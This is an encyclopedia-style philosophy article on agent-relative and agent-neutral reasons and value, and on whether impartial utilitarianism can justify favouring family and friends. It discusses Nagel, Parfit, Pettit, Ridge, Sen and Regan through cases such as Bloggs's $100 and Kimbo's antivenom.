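# Agent-relative and agent-neutral value: can impartial utility justify partiality toward family and friends?

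## The conflict between equal concern and special concern

An agent-neutral reason applies to anyone who could act on it, such as the fact that a drug would relieve someone's pain. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it. A woman pays for a boy's schooling because he is her son, and a neighbour with the same money does not have that reason. Some philosophers make the same distinction about value, holding that an outcome can be better relative to the mother than relative to the neighbour.

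The distinction matters in an old dispute about family and friendship. Most people think they may do more for their children, parents and friends than for strangers, and that often they must. Utilitarians think everyone's good counts equally. Critics have long treated the clash between these beliefs as a reason to reject utilitarianism. The usual reply is that people do more good overall when they look after their own family and friends, so an impartial standard supports a good deal of partial behaviour. The dispute is largely about how much partiality this reply can justify, and whether it would be the right reply even if it justified all the partiality that most people accept.

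### Utilitarianism as an impartial standard

The best-known statement of the theory is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill wrote that actions are right to the extent that they tend to promote happiness and wrong to the extent that they tend to produce the reverse. He meant the happiness of everyone concerned. In weighing his own happiness against other people's, a person should be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator". Henry Sidgwick, another Victorian utilitarian, wrote that no individual's good is more important than any other's from the point of view "of the Universe" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality*, 2002).

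Impartial utility is the sum of everyone's well-being, with each person's counting equally no matter who is judging. Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the available one that produces the most impartial utility. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by the value of their outcomes. Much of the writing on partiality is about consequentialism in general, but its points about equal concern apply to utilitarianism too.

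People can be counted equally without being treated equally. A doctor with two patients and one dose of a medicine gives it to the patient it will help more, even though the other patient's good counts equally. The impartial standard never gives a person's good extra weight because of their connection to the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means on a strict reading that I may not accept a pleasure if I could instead bring about a slightly larger one for a stranger, or even for an enemy. Nor may I feed my own children if I could do more good by feeding hungrier strangers. The political philosopher Brian Barry complained that this applies to all conduct a kind of impartiality that common sense expects only of judges and bureaucrats in their official work.

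Mill's critics objected that utilitarianism asks too much of people by requiring them always to act from a wish to promote the general interest of society. Mill answered that they had confused the rule of action with the motive for it. Someone who saves a drowning man does what is right, he wrote, whether he acts from duty or in hope of a reward. Mill thought that people do ninety-nine hundredths of what they do from motives other than duty, and rightly so, as long as the rule of duty does not condemn the act. He also thought that very few people have the power to benefit the public on a large scale, and those only now and then, so everybody else can attend to the few individuals whom their actions affect.

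Later philosophers have turned Mill's point into a distinction between a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is the set of rules, habits or motives by which a person decides what to do. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that people easily persuade themselves that what they want to do would be for the best. If we want someone dead, for example, it is easy to believe, falsely, that his death would improve matters. A person who consulted impartial utility before each act could therefore do worse by that standard than a person with a firm habit of not killing. So a utilitarian can consistently say that total utility determines whether an act was right and that people should seldom decide by estimating it. A *naive* impartialist uses the criterion as the decision procedure, and usually counts only the immediate benefits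 as well.

### Partiality: permitted or required, derived or basic

Partiality is giving more weight or care to people because they are one's own family, friends or associates. Some writers, including Benjamin Lange in *The Ethics of Partiality*, also count favouring oneself. A swimmer who rescues the nearer of two drowning people is not being partial to her, since he would have rescued anyone who was nearer. If he swims past her because the other person is his brother, he is being partial.

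A person can be partial in some respects and impartial in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor with five children who serves on a hiring committee. She may be impartial in caring for her children and in judging the candidates on their merits, yet prefer her own children to other people's. Most people see nothing wrong with this, but they would object if she let that preference influence the hiring decision.

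Some partiality seems merely permitted, while some seems required. An option, or prerogative, is a permission, but not a duty, to do less than the impartially best act. In Lange's examples, you might be permitted to give two units of happiness to an old friend, or keep one for yourself, when you could have given five to a stranger. Giving the five units to the stranger would not be wrong either. A special obligation, also called an associative duty, is a duty owed to particular people because of a relationship with them. If you help the stranger instead, the friend or child has a complaint, and on most accounts you have wronged them.

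Special obligations also seem to be stronger than the duties people have to everyone. In Lange's example, a parent might have to risk her life to save her child from drowning in a river, though she would not have to take the same risk for a stranger. Special obligations may also take precedence when they conflict with general duties. If your sister and a stranger both need help and you can help only one, you might have to help your sister even if the stranger's need is somewhat more urgent.

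A person can believe in options without special obligations, or the other way round. Lange thinks that most people believe in both, and this seems right. Parents who spend money on a child's piano lessons generally see this as permitted but optional, while parents who feed the child think they have to.

Philosophers also disagree about what justifies partiality where it is justified. Derived partiality is justified entirely by the impartial good it produces, while basic partiality is justified in itself, whatever its effect on the impartial total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* draws the same distinction between "derivatively" and "genuinely" special obligations, and explains it by considering what happens when partiality no longer produces the most good. Suppose I help my friends because I know what they need and can help them efficiently, but one day I could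 do more good by neglecting a friend and helping a stranger. If my reason for helping my friend was derived, I no longer have any special reason to help her, and her good counts only as much as anyone else's. If my reason was basic, I still have it, though something weightier may defeat it.

A utilitarian, or at least a consequentialist, can try to shrink this gap by counting friends' care for one another as valuable in itself, alongside happiness. But my obligation to my friends would still derive from the total value. If I could produce more of this value by helping you look after your friends than by looking after my own, I ought to help you.

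Impartial utility can support derived special obligations, but it has trouble supporting options, which would leave me free to favour my friend or not. An act utilitarian must say that I am required to favour her if doing so would produce the most good, and forbidden to if it would not. I have a free choice only when two acts tie for best. Lange concludes that derivations of this kind debunk options rather than account for them.

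### Bloggs's $100, and one child or five

The first of two test cases comes from Michael Smith's *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (2009). Bloggs can give $100 to either his child or a stranger, and the stranger would gain slightly more from it. Smith stipulates that Bloggs believes this, and that he believes the consequences are otherwise identical. So the child will not be hurt on finding out, Bloggs will not become a colder father, and nobody will follow his example. Bloggs gives the money to his child. Smith remarks that this shows Bloggs cares more about his child than about strangers, which makes him much like the rest of us.

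Suppose the child would gain 10 units of well-being and the stranger 11. Everything else is equal by stipulation, so giving the money to the stranger would produce one more unit, and by the impartial calculation Bloggs acted wrongly. More generally, an act utilitarian must choose *x* + 1 units for a stranger over *x* units for someone close if there are no further effects.

In the second case, from Richard Yetter Chappell and Darius Meissner's *The Special Obligations Objection* (2023), a parent can save either her own child's life or the lives of five other children. Parfit had earlier imagined a mother, Clare, who must choose between her child and "several strangers". If the six children have similar lives ahead of them, the naive count is five lives against one. Counting the parent's grief does little to justify saving her own child, because five other families would grieve too. Chappell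 and Meissner, who defend utilitarianism, accept that saving the five is the right act. But they deny that it would be better for parents to love their children less, because they distinguish between judging an act and recommending a state of mind.

In Bloggs's case the stakes are small and the stranger's advantage is slight, but Smith has deliberately removed all the side effects to which a utilitarian might appeal. In the second case the difference is enormous and the side effects remain. A person could also side with the parent in only one of the cases. A father who counts his own child's good at double weight would give Bloggs's money to his child, because 20 is more than 11, but would save the five other children, because five is more than two. To save his own child, he would need to give her life more than five times the weight of another child's.

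### Why most people resist the calculation

Few people would think badly of Bloggs, and many would think badly of a father who did the opposite. Common-sense morality treats the fact that someone is my child or my friend as significant, much as it treats the fact that I made a promise. Most people do not think that I may break a promise whenever doing so would bring about slightly more good. Parfit describes the ordinary view of parents similarly: I ought to save my child from some harm rather than save a stranger from a somewhat greater harm. But this priority "is not absolute", since I ought not to save my child from a cut or bruise when I could save a stranger's life. Bloggs's case is clearly one where common sense favours his child. Parfit gives no number for the case of the parent with five other children to think of, and people who are sure about Bloggs may well hesitate there.

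McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, asked people to judge agents who had helped either a relative or a stranger. When the agent did not have to choose between the two, participants judged those who helped a stranger to be more morally good and trustworthy than those who helped kin. When an agent helped a stranger *instead of* kin, the result reversed. This is roughly what one would expect if people believe in special obligations. On that view, helping a stranger is admirable because it goes beyond what one owes, but it is much less admirable when a relative goes without help as a result.

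*Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes an experiment closer to the second case, because the number of lives stayed fixed. Participants rated how right it would be to sacrifice one person, either a heroic firefighter or a notorious bank robber, to save five strangers, five cousins or five of their own children. An impartial count of lives is the same each time, yet participants rated the sacrifice as more right for cousins than for strangers, and more right still for their children. People also seem to act on such attitudes. *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* reports that, across three experiments with 1,378 participants, bystanders cooperated less with an impartial agent than with a partial one, apparently because they saw the impartial agent as less warm, not less competent.

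Such findings are good evidence that the resistance is real, but they do not show whether it is correct, since a widespread moral belief may still be a bias.

### Three possible answers

One answer is to reject partiality. On this view Bloggs should have given the money to the stranger, the parent should save the five, and the feeling that a child's being *mine* gives me a reason to favour her is a mistake. William Godwin held a view of this sort in 1793, arguing that one should rescue an archbishop from a fire before one's own mother if the archbishop's life did more good. Lange considers Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* the most forceful recent defence. It argues that morality never permits us to do less than the best.

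Another approach is to derive partiality from impartial utility. Sidgwick thought that the ordinary belief in special duties "is really maintained by a well-considered application" of the utilitarian principle. His followers agree with Godwin about the criterion of rightness, so they have to concede that Bloggs, exactly as Smith describes him, did the slightly worse thing. But they will add that real choices are hardly ever like Bloggs's, and that the world would be worse, by the impartial measure itself, if people cared for their own children no more than for anyone else's. Whether this is true, and how much favouritism it would support, are largely questions of fact. Other philosophers derive partiality from an impartial principle other than utility, for example by asking which rules everyone could reasonably accept. They are also impartialists, in the sense that they give everyone's interests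 the same standing at the most basic level, but they do not have to show that partiality raises total utility.

The remaining answer is to treat some partiality as basic. Berit Brogaard (2023) defends such a view in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, holding that our duties within special relationships are neither identical to our impartial obligations nor derived from them. A partialist in this sense can grant that the stranger would have gained more and still say that Bloggs did nothing wrong, or even that he did what he ought to have done. She need not say that the parent may let the five children die. According to Chappell and Meissner, most partialists give their own child finite extra weight, so enough other lives would outweigh it, and they then have to say how many lives are enough.

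## Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

Partialists think that part of Bloggs's reason for giving the $100 to his child is that the child is his own, while impartialists deny that this is part of his reason at the most basic level. Stating this disagreement exactly requires a definition of an agent-relative reason, which has proved surprisingly hard to give.

Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, finds an early version of the distinction in C. D. Broad, who in 1942 contrasted egoism with "ethical neutralism", the view that there is one state of affairs that everyone ought ultimately to aim at. Broad was comparing two particular theories, and it was Thomas Nagel who drew the general distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), calling the two kinds of reason "subjective" and "objective". Parfit coined the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral"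 in 1979, and Nagel later adopted them.

### Nagel's formula

Nagel thought that behind every reason there is a general principle. Let *p* stand for any person, *A* for any event (including any action), and *R* for the feature that makes the event worth promoting. The principle then has the form:

∀*p* ∀*A* [ *R*(*A*) → *p* has a reason to promote *A* ]

In words, for every person *p* and every event *A*, if *A* has the feature *R*, then *p* has a reason to promote *A*. The reason is only "prima facie", so other reasons may outweigh it. Nagel calls the reason subjective if the description of *R* mentions *p*, so that we have to know who *p* is before we can tell whether *A* has the feature. Otherwise he calls it objective. In a logician's terms, *p* is a free variable within *R* when the reason is subjective, which means that only the "for every person" at the front of the formula determines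 whom *p* refers to.

Michael Ridge, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, illustrates this with a phone call. I have a reason to phone my friend Ann because the call would make her happy. But two different principles could lie behind this reason:

∀*p* ∀*A* [ *A* will make someone happy → *p* has a reason to promote *A* ]

∀*p* ∀*A* [ *A* will make *p*'s friend happy → *p* has a reason to promote *A* ]

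If my reason comes from the "someone" principle, it is incidental that Ann is my friend. I would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call as much. You also have a reason to promote the call, perhaps by lending me your phone, even if you have never met Ann. As Nagel put it, such reasons transfer "across the gap between persons". The condition in the "friend" principle holds if we put me in for *p*, since Ann is my friend, but fails if we put you in. So this principle gives me a reason to bring about the call and gives you none, though you may have some other reason to lend me the phone.

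The formula sorts the standard examples correctly. An egoist thinks that *p* has a reason to do whatever promotes *p*'s welfare, and this reason refers back to *p*. A utilitarian thinks that *p* has a reason to do whatever promotes welfare, no matter whose. Ridge uses these two theories as a litmus test for definitions, which should clearly classify egoism as agent-relative and utilitarianism as agent-neutral.

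### Parfit's aims and Pettit's pronouns

Parfit first applies the distinction to whole moral theories. A theory is agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Utilitarianism gives Bloggs and his neighbour the same aim, that people's lives go as well as possible. Common-sense morality gives Bloggs the aim that Bloggs's child does well, and the neighbour the aim that the neighbour's child does well. On Parfit's account, one person's agent-relative reason may not be a reason for anyone else, but it can be. If Ann is your friend as well as mine, we both have an agent-relative reason to cheer her up.

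Parfit's wording is easier to use than Nagel's, but it is looser. Some moral rules, perhaps including "do not lie", seem to limit how we pursue our aims instead of giving us a further aim. The two versions agree if every reason is a reason to promote something, which Nagel took for granted and many philosophers deny.

Both versions also conflict with moral particularism. Particularists doubt that morality consists of general principles, and they usually support this doubt with holism about reasons, the view that a reason for doing something in one situation may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, give the example of cold weather, which is normally a reason to wear a coat but in Moscow may be a reason not to, if you want to impress your hosts. Family ties seem to behave similarly. The fact that a boy is her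 son gives the professor from the hiring committee a reason to help him with his homework, but arguably no reason at all to appoint him.

Nagel's formula implies that a feature that supplies a reason once must supply one wherever it appears, which holists deny. Parfit's definition counts a reason as neutral only if it is guaranteed to be a reason for everyone who could promote the same end. Holists think there are no such guarantees, because some further fact about the other person's situation might always cancel the reason. They would therefore have to call every reason agent-relative, which would make the distinction useless to them. Nagel could try building the exceptions into the reason, so that what counts in favour of the phone call is Ann's *innocent* pleasure and not, say, her pleasure at my misfortunes. Particularists answer that nobody could ever be sure of having listed all the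 exceptions.

In 1987 Philip Pettit defined an agent-relative reason as one that "cannot be fully specified without pronominal back-reference" to the person who has it. His examples are that he promised to do it, that it is in his interest, and that it is to the advantage of his children. Particularists can accept this definition because it doesn't rely on general principles. We need only check whether the full statement of a particular reason requires "he" or "his".

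Whether a pronoun is indispensable, as Pettit's definition requires, depends on what sort of thing a reason is. Suppose that reasons are facts, and that Bloggs's "this would help my child" reports the same fact as our "this would help Bloggs's child". Then we can state his reason in full without a pronoun, so by Pettit's definition it is not agent-relative. Nor is any other reason, since a name can always replace the pronoun. Ridge's example is a beer that would make him happy now, a fact he can also report by giving his initials and the exact date and time. Pettit's definition still works if some facts are irreducibly first-personal, or if a reason is a fact together with a particular way of grasping it. But a father's reason to help his own child is a clear case of agent-relativity, and we should not have to settle the metaphysics of facts before saying so.

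### Ridge's default principles

Ridge's repair keeps Nagel's variable and gives up his assumption that a reason must hold everywhere. He uses "default principles", which he had developed with Sean McKeever. A default principle contains a clause that allows for exceptions without listing them:

If any agent would promote pleasure by doing something, that fact is a reason for the agent to do it, unless another feature of the situation explains why it is not.

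This gives agent-neutral reasons. Replacing "promote pleasure" with "promote *p*'s pleasure" gives the egoist's agent-relative reasons, and replacing it with "help *p*'s child" gives a parent's. The professor's place on the hiring committee can then explain why the fact that an appointment would help her son is no reason to make it. Pettit's difficulty also disappears, because the back-reference is now in the principle and it doesn't matter whether someone states the fact with a pronoun or a name.

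Even the neutral version mentions *p*, because it refers to *p*'s doing *x*. This is unavoidable, since I cannot have a reason to perform an action that only you could perform. If a stranger is drowning beside me and you are fifty miles away, I have a reason to pull her out and you do not, although we both want her to live. Parfit had noticed that even agent-neutral reasons are relative to the agent in this sense, and he set the sense aside as irrelevant. Ridge does the same by requiring a *non-trivial* reference to *p*, where a reference is trivial if it must appear in the statement of every reason.

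One might suspect that this is a stipulation to save the distinction. In *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009) takes this suspicion seriously. He rejects several defences of the distinction, then suggests one that starts from Jonathan Dancy's contrast between favourers and enablers. A favourer counts in favour of an act, while an enabler is a condition that must hold for the favourer to do so. For example, the fact that a stranger is drowning favours my jumping in, and my being able to reach her enables that fact to be a reason for me. In the case of Bloggs, the partialist thinks that his being the child's father is one of the facts that favour giving the money, not just a condition of his being able to give it.

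Another objection is that default principles are too easy to satisfy. One example is the principle that being done in a leap year makes an act wrong, unless some other feature of the situation explains why it does not. Leap years never make acts wrong, and presumably there is always some explanation of why they do not, so the exception seems always to apply and the principle comes out true. Ridge answers that a "feature of the situation" has to be a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise. Leap years are irrelevant because they could never be a moral reason, which is a necessary truth. The exception therefore doesn't apply, and the principle is false, as it ought to be.

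### Why the objective standpoint does not mark the difference

Some philosophers have tried to explain the distinction by the standpoint from which we can recognise a reason. Dancy reads Nagel as saying, roughly, that as we set aside our own position and interests, we can still recognise agent-neutral reasons but no longer agent-relative ones.

Nagel argued in 1970 that nobody could recognise subjective reasons from a certain impersonal standpoint. He reached this conclusion through a long and controversial argument, not from the definition of "subjective", and he abandoned the argument after Nicholas Sturgeon criticised it in 1974.

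The standpoint reading also fails the litmus test. Egoists hold that an observer with no stake in Bloggs's life, on learning that some act would benefit him, can see that this gives Bloggs in particular a reason to do it, because she can see that everyone has a reason to pursue their own welfare. Other philosophers disagree. On the standpoint reading, we could not call the egoist's reasons agent-relative until this dispute was settled, and if the egoist won, they would not be agent-relative. The same goes for reasons to favour one's children. It is much better to define the terms by the form of the principle, and then argue about what an objective observer could endorse.

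### Universal, subjective and selfish

The principle "Everyone should care for their own children" is universal, since it applies to every parent and commits anyone who accepts it to judging similar parents alike. It is still agent-relative, because it gives each parent a different aim. In *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling make the same point about egoism, noting that egoists and utilitarians both offer a principle for everybody, but only utilitarians give everybody a common aim. Partialist principles are universal too, so the requirement that moral principles be universal is no objection to partialism.

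An agent-neutral principle need not be impartial. *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality* (Hammerton 2018) gives as one example the rule that each agent must ensure that no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader. This rule is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aim. The principle that everyone should promote the welfare of Bloggs's child is also agent-neutral, but it is grossly unfair to all the other children. Impartial utility is agent-neutral and also counts each person's well-being equally, and equal concern requires both features.

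Nagel's earlier term for agent-relative reasons, "subjective", can also mislead. An agent-relative reason need not depend on what the agent wants. If parents have a reason to care for their children, a father who feels nothing for his son may still have that reason. Nor does an agent-relative reason depend on who is judging. If Bloggs has an agent-relative reason to help his child, the judgement that he has it is true whether he, the disappointed stranger or a passer-by makes it.

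Agent-relative reasons are often unselfish. A mother who risks drowning to save her son acts on one. A doctor who takes the last dose of a medicine herself, because she would benefit from it most, may be acting on a purely neutral reason. By Ridge's definition, acting on an agent-relative reason need not involve favouring anybody. A utilitarian who tells people to maximise *expected* utility presumably means the utility that each agent expects, given what she knows. Because this principle refers non-trivially to the agent, the reasons it gives her are agent-relative, even though she counts everyone's happiness equally. Ridge finds this result surprising.

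### The neglect test

The clearest way to tell the two kinds of principle apart is to find a case in which a person can get others to follow a rule only by breaking it herself. Compare:

- *The own-child principle*: each parent should care for her own child.
- *The most-parents principle*: each person should bring it about that as many parents as possible care for their own children.

In ordinary life both principles tell parents to look after their children. But suppose that Maria could devote herself to a campaign for better parenting, at the price of neglecting her daughter. Two other parents, who now neglect their children, would stop if she did this, and nothing else would persuade them. If Maria looks after her daughter, one of the three parents cares for their child. If she neglects her, two do. The most-parents principle requires her to neglect her daughter. The own-child principle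 requires her not to, however many other parents she could reform. (Pettit, in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000), notes that such cases are not just abstract possibilities, since what one person does can easily change other people's incentives.)

Both principles contain the phrase "their own children", so how we classify them depends on whose children the phrase refers to. McNaughton and Rawling devised a formal test for this in *Agent-relativity and the doing-happening distinction* (1991). They rewrite each principle so that it begins "for every *x*, *x* must ensure that". The own-child principle becomes "*x* must ensure that [*x* cares for *x*'s child]". The most-parents principle becomes "*x* must ensure that [as many parents as possible care for their own children]", where "their" refers to the parents and *x* does not appear inside the brackets. A principle is agent-relative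 if *x* has to appear there.

Hammerton accepts the idea but not the word "ensure". If a gunman fires at the President and misses only because the President happens to turn his head, the gunman has obeyed "do not kill" but not "ensure that you do not kill", so these are different rules. Hammerton therefore varies the verb, using "act such that" for rules like the own-child principle and "bring it about, to the greatest degree that *x* can" for rules about totals. The test applied to what is inside the brackets stays the same.

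His examples also show that a principle can add things up and still be agent-relative. One such principle is that each parent should minimise her *own* total neglect of her children. Maria might follow it by leaving her daughter for a month to get treatment for a drinking problem that would otherwise lead to years of neglect. But the rule would not tell her to neglect her daughter for the sake of other people's children.

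Insisting that parental care has enormous value will not help a defender of parental loyalty. Whatever value the critic puts forward, the consequentialist can add it to the list of things to promote, a move that *On Defending Deontology* (McNaughton and Rawling 1998) calls the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner". The more valuable parental care is, the more two cases of it outweigh one. The defender needs a reason with a different form.

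The neglect test and Ridge's definition classify some principles differently. Ridge counts an act's being a violent assault as a neutral reason not to do it, because the reason refers to the agent only trivially. But it does not follow that I have a reason to commit one assault in order to prevent two. Cullity's *Neutral and Relative Value* (2015) likewise treats the fact that bugging your phone would violate your privacy as a reason for everyone not to do it. Hammerton, by contrast, classifies "each agent must not kill innocent people" as agent-relative, because it gives each agent a special concern with her own killings. This disagreement matters a good deal for rules against harming people but less for partiality, since "care for your own child" refers to the agent on everyone's account.

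Pettit thinks the neglect cases are a problem for anyone who accepts both the own-child principle and universality. If Maria judges it right for her to care for her daughter, she must judge it right for any parent in her position to do the same. Judging an act right means approving of it, and on Pettit's view this gives her a reason to prefer that it be done. So she has the same sort of reason to prefer that the two other parents care for their children as she has to prefer that she care for her daughter. She cannot satisfy both preferences, and putting her own case first would privilege herself, which universality seemed to rule out.

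Pettit argues that the way out is to treat "right" like "prudent". I can agree that your pension plan is prudent for you without having any reason of my own to want you to carry it out. He regards this as a substantial drawback, though not necessarily a decisive one. How serious it is depends largely on whether Maria's reason to look after her daughter comes from the judgement that doing so is right. A partialist may say that it comes mainly from the fact that the girl is her daughter. Maria can then have *some* reason to be glad when other parents do the right thing, and a much stronger reason not to neglect her own child.

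### Neutral foundations and relative rules

The neglect test can mislead us if we apply it to the wrong rule. Many utilitarians would give Maria a firm rule against neglecting her daughter, for much the same reason that Parfit gave for a firm habit of not killing. If we tested only that rule, we would wrongly conclude that these utilitarians believe in agent-relative reasons, as partialists do.

In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling classify a reason by its *ultimate* statement. Suppose Lee insures 73 Hatfield Street because it is her house. If the explanation ends there, her reason is agent-relative. If she insures it only because she thinks that people in general should insure their houses, her reason is agent-neutral. In that case, she should leave her house uninsured, other things being equal, in the unlikely event that doing so would get more people to insure theirs.

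Rule consequentialism shows why the level matters, since it justifies agent-relative rules on agent-neutral grounds. On Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people internalised it. McNaughton and Rawling expect such a code to require people to devote time and energy to their own friends and family. It would not permit Maria to break this rule to get others to keep it, so the rule is agent-relative for parents. But the rule is justified by the impersonal value of having people accept it, and if a different code would do better, that would be the code to follow. Hooker says that the agent-relativity in his theory "is derivative". An act utilitarian who recommends loyal habits also derives relative norms from a neutral base, but by the act utilitarian's criterion of rightness,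 unlike Hooker's, Maria may still have acted wrongly by following them.

McNaughton and Rawling once held, as many philosophers did, that agent-relativity separates deontology (the view that some acts are required or forbidden whether or not they produce the most good) from consequentialism. Such cases led them to change their minds. Both sides can accept agent-relative rules about one's own children, but they disagree about whether those rules rest on agent-neutral value. Someone who thinks partiality is derived and someone who thinks it is basic may therefore both accept the own-child principle and give Maria the same advice throughout her life.

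Someone who judges acts only by the value of their outcomes is committed to treating all fundamental reasons as agent-neutral only if an outcome has the same value from everyone's position. Some consequentialists believe instead in agent-relative value. On their view, Maria may correctly rank the outcome in which her own daughter is looked after above the one in which two other children are looked after.

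## Whether value itself can be agent-relative

Maria's reason to look after her daughter may refer back to Maria even if the outcome is no better relative to her than relative to anyone else. Saying that the outcome *is* better relative to her adds a claim about value. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that claims of this kind make no sense.

### Moore on "my own good"

Moore attacked egoism by asking what an egoist could mean by "my own good". A pleasure can be mine in the sense that I feel it. But when I call it good, Moore thought, I can only mean that the pleasure, or my having it, is good absolutely. Its goodness "can in no possible sense be private or belong to me". And if my having the pleasure is good absolutely, everyone has as much reason to bring it about as I do. Moore concluded that egoism contradicts itself, since it makes each person's happiness the only good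 thing there is.

This argument assumes that "good" works like "round". A ball can't be round relative to me but not relative to you. If "good" works more like "nearby", the contradiction disappears, because a shop can be near me and far from you. Michael Smith made roughly this reply in 2003, arguing that the egoist's claim is not absurd if goodness is a relation between an outcome and a person.

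Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, agrees with Bernard Williams that the egoist need not contradict himself. But he thinks Moore came close to a better objection, that egoists cannot explain why acts are right by the goodness of their outcomes, as consequentialists want to. Hurka (2020) defends Moore's suspicion of personal goods in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, arguing that "good for" is either purely descriptive or reducible to Moore's "simply good".

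### A ranking for each person

According to Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, the first consequentialist to propose agent-relative value was Amartya Sen, in *Rights and Agency* (1982). Sen called it "evaluator relativity". An ordinary consequentialist gives everyone the same ranking of outcomes and tells everyone to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available. Sen's idea was that a theory could keep the second part and give different people different rankings. In the case of partiality, each person's ranking could give extra weight to the people close to her:

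V*ₚ*(*O*) = Σ*ᵢ* *w*ₚ(*i*) × *u*ᵢ(*O*)

Here *u*ᵢ(*O*) is the well-being of person *i* in outcome *O*, and *w*ₚ(*i*) is the weight that person *p* gives to *i*. The value of an outcome relative to *p* is the sum of each person's well-being multiplied by that weight. If every weight is 1, this sum is impartial utility, and everyone ranks outcomes the same way.

Suppose that either Nadia's son will gain 10 units of well-being or Owen's daughter will gain 12. Nothing else differs between the two outcomes, and parents give their own children a weight of 2.

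| Person judging | Nadia's son gains 10 | Owen's daughter gains 12 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 × 10 = 20 | 1 × 12 = 12 | Her son gains |
| Owen | 1 × 10 = 10 | 2 × 12 = 24 | His daughter gains |
| A bystander | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 12 = 12 | Owen's daughter gains |

Nadia and Owen agree about how much each child would gain but rank the outcomes in opposite order, and according to the theory both rankings are correct. Nadia must help her son if the girl would gain less than 20, may help either child if the girl would gain exactly 20, and must help the girl if she would gain more. Under the theory, Nadia therefore has a special obligation to favor her son, not just an option to do so. In the original case, she would act wrongly if she generously gave the benefit to the girl, even though this would produce more impartial utility.

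Hammerton describes a case in which a weight of 2 is not enough. A snake has bitten Kimbo's daughter and two children he does not know. He has one dose of antivenom, which can save either his daughter, who needs all of it, or the other two, who need half each. If the three lives are equally good, a weight of 2 produces a tie, though many people think that Kimbo ought to save his daughter. A defender of the theory could raise the weight, or she could say that Kimbo's *failing* his daughter is especially bad relative to him, in addition to the loss of her life. If a nurse has the antivenom instead, a higher weight still affects how Kimbo should rank the outcomes, but the badness of his failing his daughter does not, because he is not the one acting.

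If agent-relative value is coherent, a consequentialist theory can treat partiality as basic while still telling people to promote the good. This wouldn't help a utilitarian justify partiality, because the extra weight given to family and friends does not come from impartial utility. If agent-relative value is not coherent, defenders of partiality have to derive it from the impartial good or defend it as a duty that does not depend on the value of outcomes.

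### Regan's reply to Sen

Sen supported his proposal with an analogy. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles south but not from five miles east, and both judgements can be objectively true. Perhaps an outcome can likewise be good from one moral position but not from another.

Regan accepts Sen's point that Everest looks different from different places, but not the analogy with value. In his example a boy breaks his leg. The boy's father says this is terrible, and another man says it is a shame but not as bad as all that. We understand why Everest looks different from the south, because different light reaches the eye there. The two men are judging the same broken leg, and Regan finds nothing in the moral case that corresponds to the light. The nearest he can get to Sen's idea is that the father *ought to care more* about the leg, which seems to him a different claim.

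He then asks whether agent-relative value, even if coherent, could explain why acts are right. Suppose Owen helps his daughter. If Nadia's ranking entitles her to say that the other outcome was simply better, she has to say that Owen acted rightly but produced the worse outcome. To explain why he was right, she must appeal to his ranking, which she thinks is mistaken. Suppose instead that "better relative to Owen" just means "what Owen is required to bring about". Then nobody is mistaken, but the phrase only restates that his act is required, without explaining why.

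So the judgements have to work as they do with Everest, with each person's position forming part of what that person means. Nadia can then say truly that her son's gain is better from the position of his parent, but she can say just as truly that the girl's gain is better from the position of the girl's parent. Although Nadia is the boy's mother, neither judgement implies that she should act on the ranking from her own position, so it is unclear why she should act on the first judgement. An impartial consequentialist does not face this question because, on that view, there is only one ranking.

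Regan concedes that this argument is weaker than the others, and that consequentialists perhaps should not insist on such a complete explanation. A defender of agent-relative value could treat acting on one's own ranking as a basic principle, much as a utilitarian treats promoting the good. This reply seems fair, but it means that part of the case for Nadia's partiality comes from a principle about what she should do rather than from the value of the outcome.

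Sen's proposal can also require people to lead others into acting wrongly. If Nadia asks Owen which child to help, he should, on his ranking, say "my daughter", although he knows that it would be wrong for Nadia to help her. An impartial consequentialist may also have to give insincere advice, for example to someone who always does the opposite of what he is told, but the adviser is then still trying to get the other person to do the right thing. Hammerton replies that common sense forbids us to manipulate others into acting wrongly, and that the theory can include this by ranking Owen's manipulating Nadia as worse relative to Owen than his daughter's missing the benefit. Regan had considered a similar move, in which Owen values Nadia's acting rightly, and thought it too gimmicky to pursue. Such a clause can be added consistently, but it looks copied from an existing belief about duty. Parfit's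 Parent's Dilemma, in which parents who each favour their own children leave all the children worse off, is a further problem for the theory.

Regan doubts that the theory would satisfy people who believe in duties to their children, either. Most parents would admit that a benefit to a neighbour's child is just as good as the same benefit to their own, but would help their own anyway. Many people also see a difference between a father who rescues his own son from a fire instead of another boy and a father who persuades the fire brigade to do the same, although the weighted totals are equal.

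### Smith, Dreier and Portmore

The proposal attracted defenders despite Regan's objections, largely because it seemed to remove a puzzle about common-sense morality, which seems to tell Kimbo to bring about the worse of two outcomes. That can look irrational. Douglas Portmore thinks people are drawn to consequentialism by the idea that it can never be wrong to bring about the best available outcome. Kimbo can accept this idea and save his daughter if saving her is best relative to him. James Dreier went further in 1993, suggesting that ordinary moralists have always been trying to maximise the good, but on an agent-centred understanding of it.

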